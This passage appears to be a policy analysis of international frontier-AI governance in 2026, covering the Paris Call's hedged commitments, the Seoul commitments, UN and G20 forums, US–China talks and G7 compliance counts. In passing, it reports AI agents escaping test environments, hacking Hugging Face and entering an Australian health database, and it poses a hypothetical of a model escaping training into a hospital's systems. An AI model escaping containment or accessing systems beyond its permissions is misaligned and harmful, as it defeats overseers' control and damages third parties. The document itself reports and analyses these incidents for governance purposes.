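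The United States had meanwhile taken a different approach. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised to have internal controls, have an independent auditor assess those controls, and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation. The US government would have had little reason to accept a G7 text that gave governments more oversight.

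A government that dislikes a text open for signature can refuse to sign it but can't stop others from signing. France also had little time, since its G7 presidency would end 52 days after the meeting and the United States would take over.

The format also let France include parties outside the G7. Eight of the ten companies on the first list of signatories had sent executives to the Evian lunch, so the hosts may well have started from that guest list. Bahrain also signed, although it is not a democracy.

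### Who signed

There are two official lists of signatories. The earlier one, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The later list therefore has nine governments and nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia.

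The Dutch list is better to use because it is later and Canada had noted that the declaration was still open to endorsements. Neither government explains why Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch list. It may have withdrawn, or officials may have listed it by mistake earlier. Canada also names four civil society supporters that the Dutch page omits: LawZero (led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri.

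Four of the seven G7 countries are on the Dutch list: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. The United States, Germany and Italy are not, nor is the EU. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Macron wrote afterwards that participants had committed to better public risk assessments, faster alerts and accountability for developers (Open Magazine, *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*), though this describes the signatories better than everyone at the meeting.

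None of the absent governments or companies appears to have given a reason. Google and Meta can't be opposed to voluntary promises in general, since both signed the White House accord. They may prefer to deal with one government. Germany's absence is harder to understand, because Chancellor Friedrich Merz had signed a more demanding appeal in September.

Only three of the nine companies (Cohere, Mistral and Synthesia) have their headquarters in a country whose government signed. Four are American, Black Forest Labs is German and Domyn is Italian. This weakens the Call considerably, because its strictest passage relies on national authorities.

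### What the signatories promised

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, help with weapons and loss of control. They agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. A standard format would be progress because results depend so much on the testing method. The signatories also recognise that the institute network can help make results comparable.

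On accountability, they promise "strict compliance" with the safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, backed by independent evaluation. This is the firmest sentence in the Call, but its effect depends on each country's standards. It gives companies nothing to comply with where there are no standards, and in the EU it mostly repeats duties they already have under the AI Act.

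Developers separately promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support outside evaluation, with several qualifications. They also commit to "fail-safe mechanisms" that can restrict, pause or shut down a model, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use is valuable because a model can do damage before its release, as the incidents during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026 showed. However, the Call sets no conditions under which developers must use these mechanisms.

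Other passages are weaker still. Developers "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration (altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests) but promise nothing specific about it. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders, but do not promise to pass any.

All signatories commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" for incidents, but the detailed wording is much more cautious. Signatories see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments also promise to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, who have reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks. Outsiders can easily check whether governments keep this promise.

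| Promise | Qualifying words | What a signatory can still avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Publish evaluation findings | "non-sensitive" | Publishing any result it considers sensitive, which could include the most alarming ones |
| Create a public repository | "could encompass" | Contributing any particular kind of test or result |
| Support independent evaluation | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Outside tests of a model that the developer itself considers low-risk |
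| Support independent evaluation | "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" | Giving evaluators more access than they already have |
| Maintain shutdown mechanisms | "within their control" | Responsibility for copies that run on other people's computers |
| Share information about incidents | "recognize the value" | A duty to report any particular incident by any particular date |

Some of these qualifications are reasonable. A developer should not publish the exact prompts that make a model design a pathogen, and it can't switch off a model that someone has already downloaded. The phrase about existing practices is much harder to defend, because a company can use it to justify changing nothing.

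Suppose a signatory's new model breaks out of its test environment during training and gets into a hospital's computers in another country. Under the Call, the developer must have a way to stop the model. It is much less clear whether the developer must tell the hospital's government, because the passage on sharing covers exchanges between companies and governments, between governments, "or between AI companies". A developer that alerted only its competitors could argue that it had acted in the spirit of the text. If the developer were American, its own government would not be a signatory, and the hospital might discover the break-in before anyone warned it.

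The published versions also differ by one word. The French and Dutch texts include "verification" among the areas where the participants want immediate results, but Canada's text does not. The word may have been added late, but it makes little practical difference because the signatories named nobody to check whether they keep their promises.

### From mandatory testing to testing "where appropriate"

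The Paris Call cites earlier efforts it builds on, including the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", an appeal led by Norway and Finland that political leaders issued on 21 September 2026. The first list of signatories, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, put the number of countries at 21. The difference may come from a late endorsement, or from counting Finland's president and prime minister separately.

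These leaders called on companies, none of which signed, to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating a new institution that could set standards and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Seven weeks after the September appeal called for mandatory testing, the Paris text called for testing "where appropriate". In exchange, it gained the signatures of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and of three G7 governments (France, Japan and the United Kingdom) that had not signed the September appeal by the day after its release. Five governments signed both: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. They gave up nothing by signing the Paris text, since they can still make testing mandatory at home, but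 there is a risk that they will treat the companies' signatures as a reason not to.

### What happened to the Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the best guide to what the companies' promises are worth. Sixteen companies made these commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The original 16 included Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, so the Seoul text covered a wider range of developers than the Paris Call.

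Each company promised to publish a safety policy by the next summit, in February 2025. The policy would define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. This promise is stricter than anything in the Paris Call, which has no thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds, and had only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing its models.

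France also hosted the February 2025 summit, and by then the emphasis had shifted from safety to adoption, as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes. Companies' safety frameworks barely featured in the official programme. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that participating organisations hurriedly arranged presentations about them in hotels around Paris.

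By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed had published policies, according to the testing group METR. They included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Mistral. Researchers at SaferAI scored the 12 policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them between 8 and 35 percent. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gave no developer an overall safety grade above C+.

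Both organisations want stricter rules and graded the companies against more demanding criteria than the companies had agreed to in Seoul, so the low marks do not prove that any company broke a promise. They suggest that companies will often publish a document when there is a clear deadline, but will decide for themselves how demanding it should be. Although SaferAI supported the Paris Call, it is weaker than the Seoul commitments on this point because it sets no deadline and requires no particular document.

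California now requires large frontier developers by law to publish a safety framework and follow it, which was part of what companies offered in Seoul. If the Paris Call has an important effect, it may well be because governments also turn parts of it, such as the shutdown clause, into legal requirements.

### Companies as co-authors of the rules

Developers know things about their models that governments don't. They can see how a model behaved overnight in training and pause it the next morning without waiting for a parliament. Officials who write rules without them may require useless tests or miss a danger that the company's engineers all know about. The shutdown clause shows why it helps to have companies sign, because only they can build such a mechanism, and they can start immediately.

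Companies have also asked for rules. In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. They agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role (Constantin, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, 2026). On a single day in early December, all three companies called for strict limits (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits with evaluators embedded in companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases (summarised in AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026).

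Amodei's proposal contrasts with the Paris Call, which Anthropic had signed less than a month earlier and under which it supports outside evaluation "as appropriate". Anthropic may have wanted more and others refused, since a text that nine companies and nine governments can all sign tends towards what the most reluctant will accept. It is also easier for a company to request a law that may never pass than to accept a specific duty now. The drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies or governments asked for the qualifying words. But companies had an obvious interest in them, and anyone who later judges a company's conduct under the Call will have to apply them.

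David Sacks, a White House adviser, had a different objection. He called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Strict rules can protect large companies from smaller ones. A $5 million audit would take 0.05 percent of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 percent at one that earns $50 million. Sacks is not a neutral critic, since the administration he advises prefers self-regulation. His objection is also weak when applied to the Paris Call, which imposes hardly any fixed costs and has small companies among its signatories. Its terms are more likely to be too easy for everyone.

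CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, made that criticism as soon as the Call appeared. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA said the text lacked teeth, and also notes that it sets no shared risk limits. No signatory appears to have replied publicly. A defender could answer that common limits require comparable tests, which the evaluation framework is supposed to provide. That is a fair reason for not setting limits in November 2026, but the signatories could still have agreed on a date for proposing them.

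CeSIA's complaint also suggests a better division of labour. Developers are well placed to advise on how to test a model and what the results mean, but less suited to deciding which results are unacceptable, because most of the harm would fall on people other than their shareholders. Governments can take developers' advice without giving them a veto over the limits, just as they consult drug companies about clinical trials but decide for themselves whether to approve a medicine.

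## How the small groups relate to the UN, the G20 and countries outside

The G7, the signatories of the Paris Call and the other small groups working on AI chose their own members. Several bodies with more or different members also deal with AI, and each has something the G7 lacks, such as universal membership, the power to bind states or China's participation.

| Body | Who takes part | What it can do that the G7 cannot | Main limit |
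|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Give all governments an assessment by experts from every region | Makes no policy recommendations |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | Let any country put its concerns to all the others | Ends in a summary that binds nobody |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Adopt decisions that bind every UN member | China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto |
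| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Bring China, India and Brazil into a leaders' agreement | Needs consensus among rivals |
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Put China and the main companies in the same room | The host picks the subject |
| US–China talks | Two governments | Deal directly with the other major developer state | Everyone else is absent |

The G7 doesn't need permission from any of these bodies, and its members belong to most of them. A G7 government can therefore choose where to raise a subject. In 2026 France raised frontier AI at the G7, at the Security Council and at its own meeting in Paris within five months.

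### The UN's scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in a single resolution, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. But in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. No other G7 country voted against or abstained.

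The panel is close to what Canada and France proposed in 2018, which American opposition kept from becoming a G7 project. The United States could not block the panel because the UN General Assembly can decide by majority.

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) estimated that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent. It found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A government without a testing institute can use the panel's work to check what companies tell it. But the panel reviews existing research and does not test models itself, so it depends on what companies and the testing institutes publish. Its co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the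 evidence.

The panel presented the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), describes all 193 UN members as taking part, but the UN's count is probably the better figure. More than 60 ministers came, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

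The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only type of participant to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most others ranked safety first. This helps to explain why the UN and G7 texts differ so much. Most governments represented in Geneva have no companies to which the G7 code would apply. They want to be able to use AI and to judge the systems they buy.

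According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found emerging agreement in four areas: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of the four is specifically about testing dangerous models.

The most practical idea from Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which the UN would link existing initiatives without setting up a global regulator. Costa Rica proposed "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), this could start with shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that all participating countries can read. Three months later, the G7's digital ministers were still discussing how to coordinate on risks and incidents, so neither the UN nor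 the G7 had a finished system that the other could use.

### The Security Council and a deadline of one year

France used its presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 to convene a ministerial meeting on frontier AI on the 23rd. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems.

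Shortly before the meeting, the UN panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

The Council invited four outside speakers: Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, and the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Hugging Face (Clément Delangue). All four asked for better reporting of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio wanted a common definition of an incident, Altman wanted fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and Amodei wanted governments to be told about any that affect global security. Delangue went furthest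 and suggested requiring companies to share the full record of what an agent did.

The governments disagreed more. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write rules together within the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had taken much the same position on the Global Partnership on AI in 2020.

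The UN Security Council can bind every UN member, which no other body in the table can do. But the United States has a veto and opposes global governance of AI, and China and Russia have vetoes too. A binding resolution on frontier models therefore looks very unlikely for now. The Council could still be useful after a serious incident, because it can meet within hours and its members already have representatives in New York.

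Two months later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He was speaking at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards those risks require, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

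The deadline is tight. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, 38 days after the call, so his successor will have to take it up. The Global Dialogue, the obvious place to discuss such a framework, will meet for only two days in 2027, on 3 and 4 May in New York, and has no mandate to meet after that. For comparison, the G7 took 163 days to agree on a voluntary code among eight parties.

A year is probably enough for UN members to agree on a set of principles, but it seems far too short for independent oversight of companies whose own government objects. Negotiators could make better use of the time by agreeing on the definition of an incident. All the outside speakers' proposals need one, and it would place very little burden on companies.

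### The G20 from Johannesburg to London

The G20 could in principle give AI rules the backing of more countries than the small groups can, without needing agreement across the whole UN. It endorsed a version of the OECD's AI principles in 2019, and its work on AI since then has depended heavily on which country held the presidency.

South Africa held the G20 presidency in 2025 and set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation. Its main concern was development, and the leaders' declaration from Johannesburg that November backed an "AI for Africa" initiative to widen access to computing power and skills. The United States boycotted the summit, and the other members adopted the declaration over its objections. However, a text on AI has limited use without the country that leads in developing it.

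The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026. It narrowed the agenda to growth and deregulation, energy, and new technology, did not invite South Africa, and planned the leaders' summit for December in Miami. With those priorities, it had little reason to propose common limits on frontier models. Officials still raised the subject within the G20, as Andrew Bailey did in August and Evan Solomon did in September.

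The United Kingdom will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants to take international norms on AI to the group, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), which reported the plan after Macron's November meeting in Paris. The French word *normes* covers both technical standards and broader rules of conduct. China, Russia and the United States might all accept a technical standard for measuring whether a model can write cyberattacks, but they are much less likely to agree on rules for what a government must do about a model that can.

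Britain is well placed to seek a G20 agreement on testing methods, because it coordinates the network of testing institutes. Such an agreement would be one way to bring testers from China, which is not in the network, into the same work. But the American government delayed British tests of American models as recently as September, and it could be equally wary of methods China had helped write.

### The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

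A separate series of summits has come closest to addressing the G7's subject, advanced AI, with China taking part. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The G7 had published its code of conduct, without China, two days earlier.

South Korea kept safety as the main focus in 2024, and France shifted the focus to adoption in 2025. India broadened the agenda further in February 2026, when it hosted the first of these summits in the Global South, in New Delhi.

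The New Delhi summit was more inclusive than the one at Bletchley Park but less focused. Global Partners Digital, a human rights group that took part, complains in *The AI Governance Void* (2026) that virtually every AI topic appeared in the programme, which made it hard to build a coalition around any of them. The American delegation warned against centralised control of AI, according to The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026). Switzerland will host the next summit.

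The first two summits led to the most durable results: government testing institutes, a network linking them, an international scientific report and a set of company safety policies. These have their own staff or authors and have survived later changes in the summits' emphasis. This is some evidence for starting with a narrow subject, although the Bletchley Park summit also took place when governments were unusually alarmed about AI and the American government was more willing to discuss its dangers.

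### How G7 texts reach other countries

Japan created the main route by which the Hiroshima texts reach countries outside the G7. In May 2024 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an OECD ministerial meeting with 49 countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. Most of them belonged to the OECD. The group had 57 countries and the EU by October 2025, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and 69 countries and the EU by August 2026, according to 春夏冬.

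Later members, including Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria and Vietnam, have made the group more diverse. Few of these countries would be expected in a group of rich democracies. A parallel Partners' Community for companies, international organisations and civil society groups grew from 16 members in February 2025 to 52 in October 2026.

Joining the Friends Group obliges a country to do almost nothing. *Supporters*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes members as supporting "the spirit of" the Hiroshima process. They don't have to pass a law, name an authority, persuade their companies to report to the OECD or attend meetings. When the group met in Tokyo in March 2026, 34 of its 66 members took part and nine countries sent a minister, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026).

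The plan from the Tokyo meeting (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026) is also entirely voluntary. Its most useful projects help governments with limited resources. The World Bank and Japan will run courses on AI skills, Thailand will host a workshop to test an OECD policy toolkit with its neighbours, and Singapore and Japan will extend a comparison between Southeast Asia's AI guide and the G7 code. That comparison could save a Malaysian firm from preparing two sets of documents.

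Companies lead many of the other items, and several of these items describe work the companies were already doing. Anthropic's entry lists its existing Transparency Hub, safety policy and economic index. Autodesk's gives the number of students and teachers with free access to its software. SaferAI's workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI is one of the few projects that deal directly with the dangers the G7 code puts first.

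The light obligations explain much of the growth in membership, and they are not necessarily a mistake. A country that joins gets training, contacts and some familiarity with the code, and may be more ready to adopt parts of it later. But the number of members is a poor measure of the code's influence. The G7 has also promoted the code inconsistently. While Japan was recruiting supporters for the Hiroshima process, the G7 leaders left it out of all their texts at Evian, as Tanner and colleagues noticed.

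Standards bodies are a slower route but may matter more. The October chair's statement names the international bodies ISO and IEC and the European bodies ETSI, CEN and CENELEC. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. If experts from G7 countries proposed a method for testing whether an AI agent stays within its permissions, and ISO and IEC adopted it, a Brazilian or Kenyan regulator who later wrote a testing rule would have a good reason to start from that method.

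Countries outside the small groups have a say in ISO, where national standards bodies vote and China takes an active part. In practice, large companies and rich countries have more influence because they can pay engineers to attend years of meetings. A poor country's vote counts the same in the final ballot, but it comes after most of the drafting.

The OECD puts more direct pressure on countries that want to join it. Its committees review a candidate's laws and policies against OECD standards, including the recommendation on AI, before the members vote on admission. Indonesia and Thailand have applied. The prospect of membership gives them a much stronger incentive to follow the OECD's AI principles than the Friends Group offers, though the principles are far more general than the G7 code.

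### The legitimacy objection

At the New Delhi summit, Guterres said that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries", as UN India (2026) reported. The argument behind that remark has four premises:

1. People whom a rule seriously affects should have some say in it.
2. Frontier AI seriously affects people in every country.
3. What the G7 agrees shapes the rules outside it.
4. People outside the G7 have little or no say in what it agrees.

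If all four are true, the G7 should not set rules for frontier AI on its own.

The principle that affected people should have a say is attractive but can't be absolute. American interest rates affect people everywhere, and hardly anyone thinks Brazilians should vote on them. The principle is more convincing for severe harms that people can't avoid by their own choices, like those at issue here. A pathogen designed with a model's help could spread beyond the country that regulated the model.

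Few people in the debate dispute that frontier AI affects every country. The French presidency recognised in October that the risks are "inherently global". The case of Australia's health database is a small example. The company was American, and the victim was in Australia, which is outside the G7 and had no part in writing the G7 code meant to guide the developer.

It is less clear whether the G7 shapes the rules elsewhere. The objection is fairly mild as long as countries can ignore the code without penalty. It would become stronger if the G7's texts started to work, for example because ISO adopted them or governments refused to buy from companies that did not follow them. Anyone who wants the G7 to be effective therefore has reason to take the objection seriously.

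There is good evidence that countries outside the small groups lack a say. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles, the Bletchley declaration and a G7 ministers' statement. It found that 118 countries, or 61 percent of the UN's members, were party to none of them, and that most of these countries were in the Global South.

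The advisory body also found that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven initiatives. One of the initiatives was a G7 text, so no other country could have joined all seven, which makes the finding less informative. The figure of 118 does not have this problem, but it leaves out UN texts such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all of UNESCO's members adopted.

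A seat at the UN does not guarantee influence. In Geneva, 163 delegations could speak, but the meeting made no decisions. According to the UN panel, most of the governments represented there could not assess a frontier model even if a company offered them one. Formal inclusion would do more good if it came with technical help. Participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, which would give countries some capacity to run and test models themselves.

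### Starting small and letting others join

The usual reply is that small groups can write a first version of the rules, and other countries can join once they see that it works. Chatham House argues similarly for coalitions focused on a single problem, such as watermarking or detecting deepfakes. It argues that these coalitions could prevent gridlock at the UN and produce standards that others adopt.

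The OECD's AI principles, the Financial Stability Board and the Paris Call are earlier examples of initiatives that expanded to include countries from outside the group that started them.

The Friends Group is the most direct test of the Hiroshima code, and the results so far are mixed. Countries have joined, but there is little sign that the new members have turned the code into rules of their own. They also haven't been able to change the text, which is the same as in 2023. Organisations from 13 of the group's countries are not eligible to report to the OECD on how they follow the code. At least 124 UN members remain outside the group. That is close to the advisory body's figure of 118, although the two figures measure different things.

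The reply is therefore a stronger defence of how the G7 might proceed than of what it has done. Letting other countries join a finished text answers the complaint that they lack access, but not the complaint that they had no say in writing it. The Financial Stability Board is a better model than the Friends Group in this respect, because countries that joined later got seats in the body that writes the recommendations. The Financial Action Task Force is a worse model, because countries complied for fear of being put on its lists, whether or not they agreed with the rules.

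The G7 could partly meet the objection without giving up the advantage of having eight parties take the final decision. During its promised review of the code, it could invite Friends Group members to propose changes, then publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. It could also ask the OECD to open the reporting framework to organisations from every Friends Group member.

### China's absence

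China's exclusion is a different problem from that of the 118 countries. According to the UN panel, companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models. The G7's rules would therefore still miss China's leading developers if it consulted all 118 countries but not China, while admitting China would leave most of the 118 no better represented.

How much China's absence from the G7 matters depends on a rule's purpose. G7 members can warn one another about incidents, rehearse a banking crisis or compare test results without China and still benefit fully. China's absence matters more for restrictions on dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

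If every G7 developer restricts models that can take over a company network, but a Chinese developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model nine months later, the G7's rule delays attackers by at most nine months. That delay has little value unless hospitals and banks use it to repair their systems. Likewise, China gains little from restricting its own models if American or French companies publish similar ones.

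China says it wants to work through wider institutions. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) points out that China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN, while the United States does. China is also building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a meeting in Shanghai. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that none of the signatories was Western and few were African, and thought the organization was more about optics than commitments.

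The American-led Pax Silica had 24 signatories by then, including the EU and Germany, which joined in June. It deals with supply chains, so it is not a direct rival to the Chinese organisation, but some of the same participants worried that the two would divide countries into camps. Such a division would make it harder for the G7 to present its code as neutral.

The G7 has reasons to keep China out. Its members would be reluctant to tell a rival which of their banks has an unrepaired flaw, and China would gain a veto over every agreed text. Adding China would probably make the group less useful for what it can already do, with little hope of agreement on anything else. It makes more sense to deal with China in another forum.

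### The US–China talks of September and November 2026

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The Center on International Cooperation describes the result as a narrow deal on incidents. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November.

The November talks covered more topics but produced fewer verifiable results. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said the two sides had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such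 agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

The G7 has produced far more written text than these talks between the United States and China, which have yielded only a channel and some remarks to the press. But the UN panel estimates that the two countries have about 90 percent of the computing power. The channel also gives American officials someone to call if they learn that an AI agent has escaped from a Chinese laboratory, which no G7 text could have done.

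The talks also show that the American government objects to bodies in which other countries could outvote it or set rules for its companies, not to every international discussion of AI risk. In talks between two governments, neither can outvote the other and either can walk away. This suits both and makes a narrow agreement more likely than anything on the UN's agenda. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much until the two countries cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond to incidents with open-weight models.

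Bilateral talks between the United States and China do not make rule-making more legitimate, since they exclude 191 UN members, compared with 186 for the G7. A dispute over Taiwan or chip exports could also halt the talks when they are most needed. The other G7 governments do not take part, and neither side has published a promise to pass warnings on. If a Chinese model got into a Canadian hospital's computers and Beijing told Washington, Canada would have to rely on American goodwill to find out. The G7 could partly address this by asking its members to pass on any warning about another member's systems, whatever its source.

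## What the cases show about changing chairs and keeping promises

If the G7 members agreed to pass on warnings about one another's AI systems, the agreement would have to survive a change of chair every January, and each government would have to act on it. The most systematic evidence on both points comes from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which counts the promises leaders make at each summit and scores how well members have kept a sample of them a year later.

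### Counting the leaders' promises on AI

Kirton, who directs the group, published the counts below in December 2025.

| Summit year and host | Leaders' AI commitments | What to know about the number |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, Canada | 24 | Kirton's own itemised list has 23 |
| 2019, France | 1 | A promise to share research and best practices |
| 2020, United States | 0 | The leaders made only five commitments on any subject |
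| 2021, United Kingdom | 1 | A promise to rally partners around a common approach |
| 2022, Germany | 0 | The leaders made 23 other digital commitments |
| 2023, Japan | 6 | Leaves out the Code of Conduct, which came five months after the summit |
| 2024, Italy | 25 | Leaves out 31 AI commitments that ministers made in March |
| 2025, Canada | 70 | Includes 22 on quantum technology |

The figures add up to 127, or 105 without quantum technology. Canada hosted the summits that produced 72 of those 105, so which country chairs affects how much leaders say about AI.

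The group's coders follow the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). It defines a commitment as a public, politically binding promise of future action, agreed by all the leaders and precise enough to measure. A sentence with several aims usually counts as several commitments. The Charlevoix sentence promising to involve women, underrepresented groups and marginalised people in creating AI counts as three. The 2025 sentence "We will power AI now and into the future" counts as one, and so does the 2023 instruction to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to the G7's most important text on AI.

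Repetition also raises the count. In 2024 the leaders mentioned their action plan for AI at work in two parts of the communiqué, and did the same with the planned brand for companies that follow the Code of Conduct. Kirton's list includes all four mentions.

Other people in the same group get different totals. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* counts 23 AI commitments for 2018 instead of 24, and its percentages for 2024 imply 28 or 29 instead of 25. These coding differences are too small to explain the fall from 24 commitments to one after Charlevoix, and that fall shows that the leaders had largely lost interest.

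The counts can't show whether a promise was new, difficult or important. Leaders at Canada's 2025 summit made eight times as many promises on AI as those at Japan's in 2023, but Japan's presidency produced a code for frontier developers, while Canada's concentrated on adoption. The counts also leave out work below the leaders' level. In 2020, when leaders promised nothing on AI, G7 science and technology ministers agreed to launch the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).

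The group does not seem to have published a count of AI commitments for the 2026 summit. *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton 2026) reports 182 commitments across all subjects, including 21 in the statement on economic growth and 14 in the one on children's safety online. The growth statement has only three sentences on AI and finance, so the AI count is probably low. Yet the leaders spent a working lunch at Evian on frontier models, which they had not done at Kananaskis.

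Kirton's figures show that the digital share of commitments fell from 9 percent in 2016 (30 of 342) to 6 percent in 2017 (11 of 180). This contradicts Bitter's account, in which the share grew at every summit from 2009, reaching 47 percent in 2025, until Evian broke the trend. The 2025 figure looks more like an exception, which the host created by giving AI and quantum technology a statement each.

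### What outlasted a presidency

The reporting framework for the Code of Conduct is the clearest case of work that continued through several changes of chair. In March 2024 the G7 ministers agreed only "to explore the development of mechanisms" for monitoring the code, according to the UK government's *G7 ministerial declaration*. But the OECD's staff kept the work going under Italy, Canada and France.

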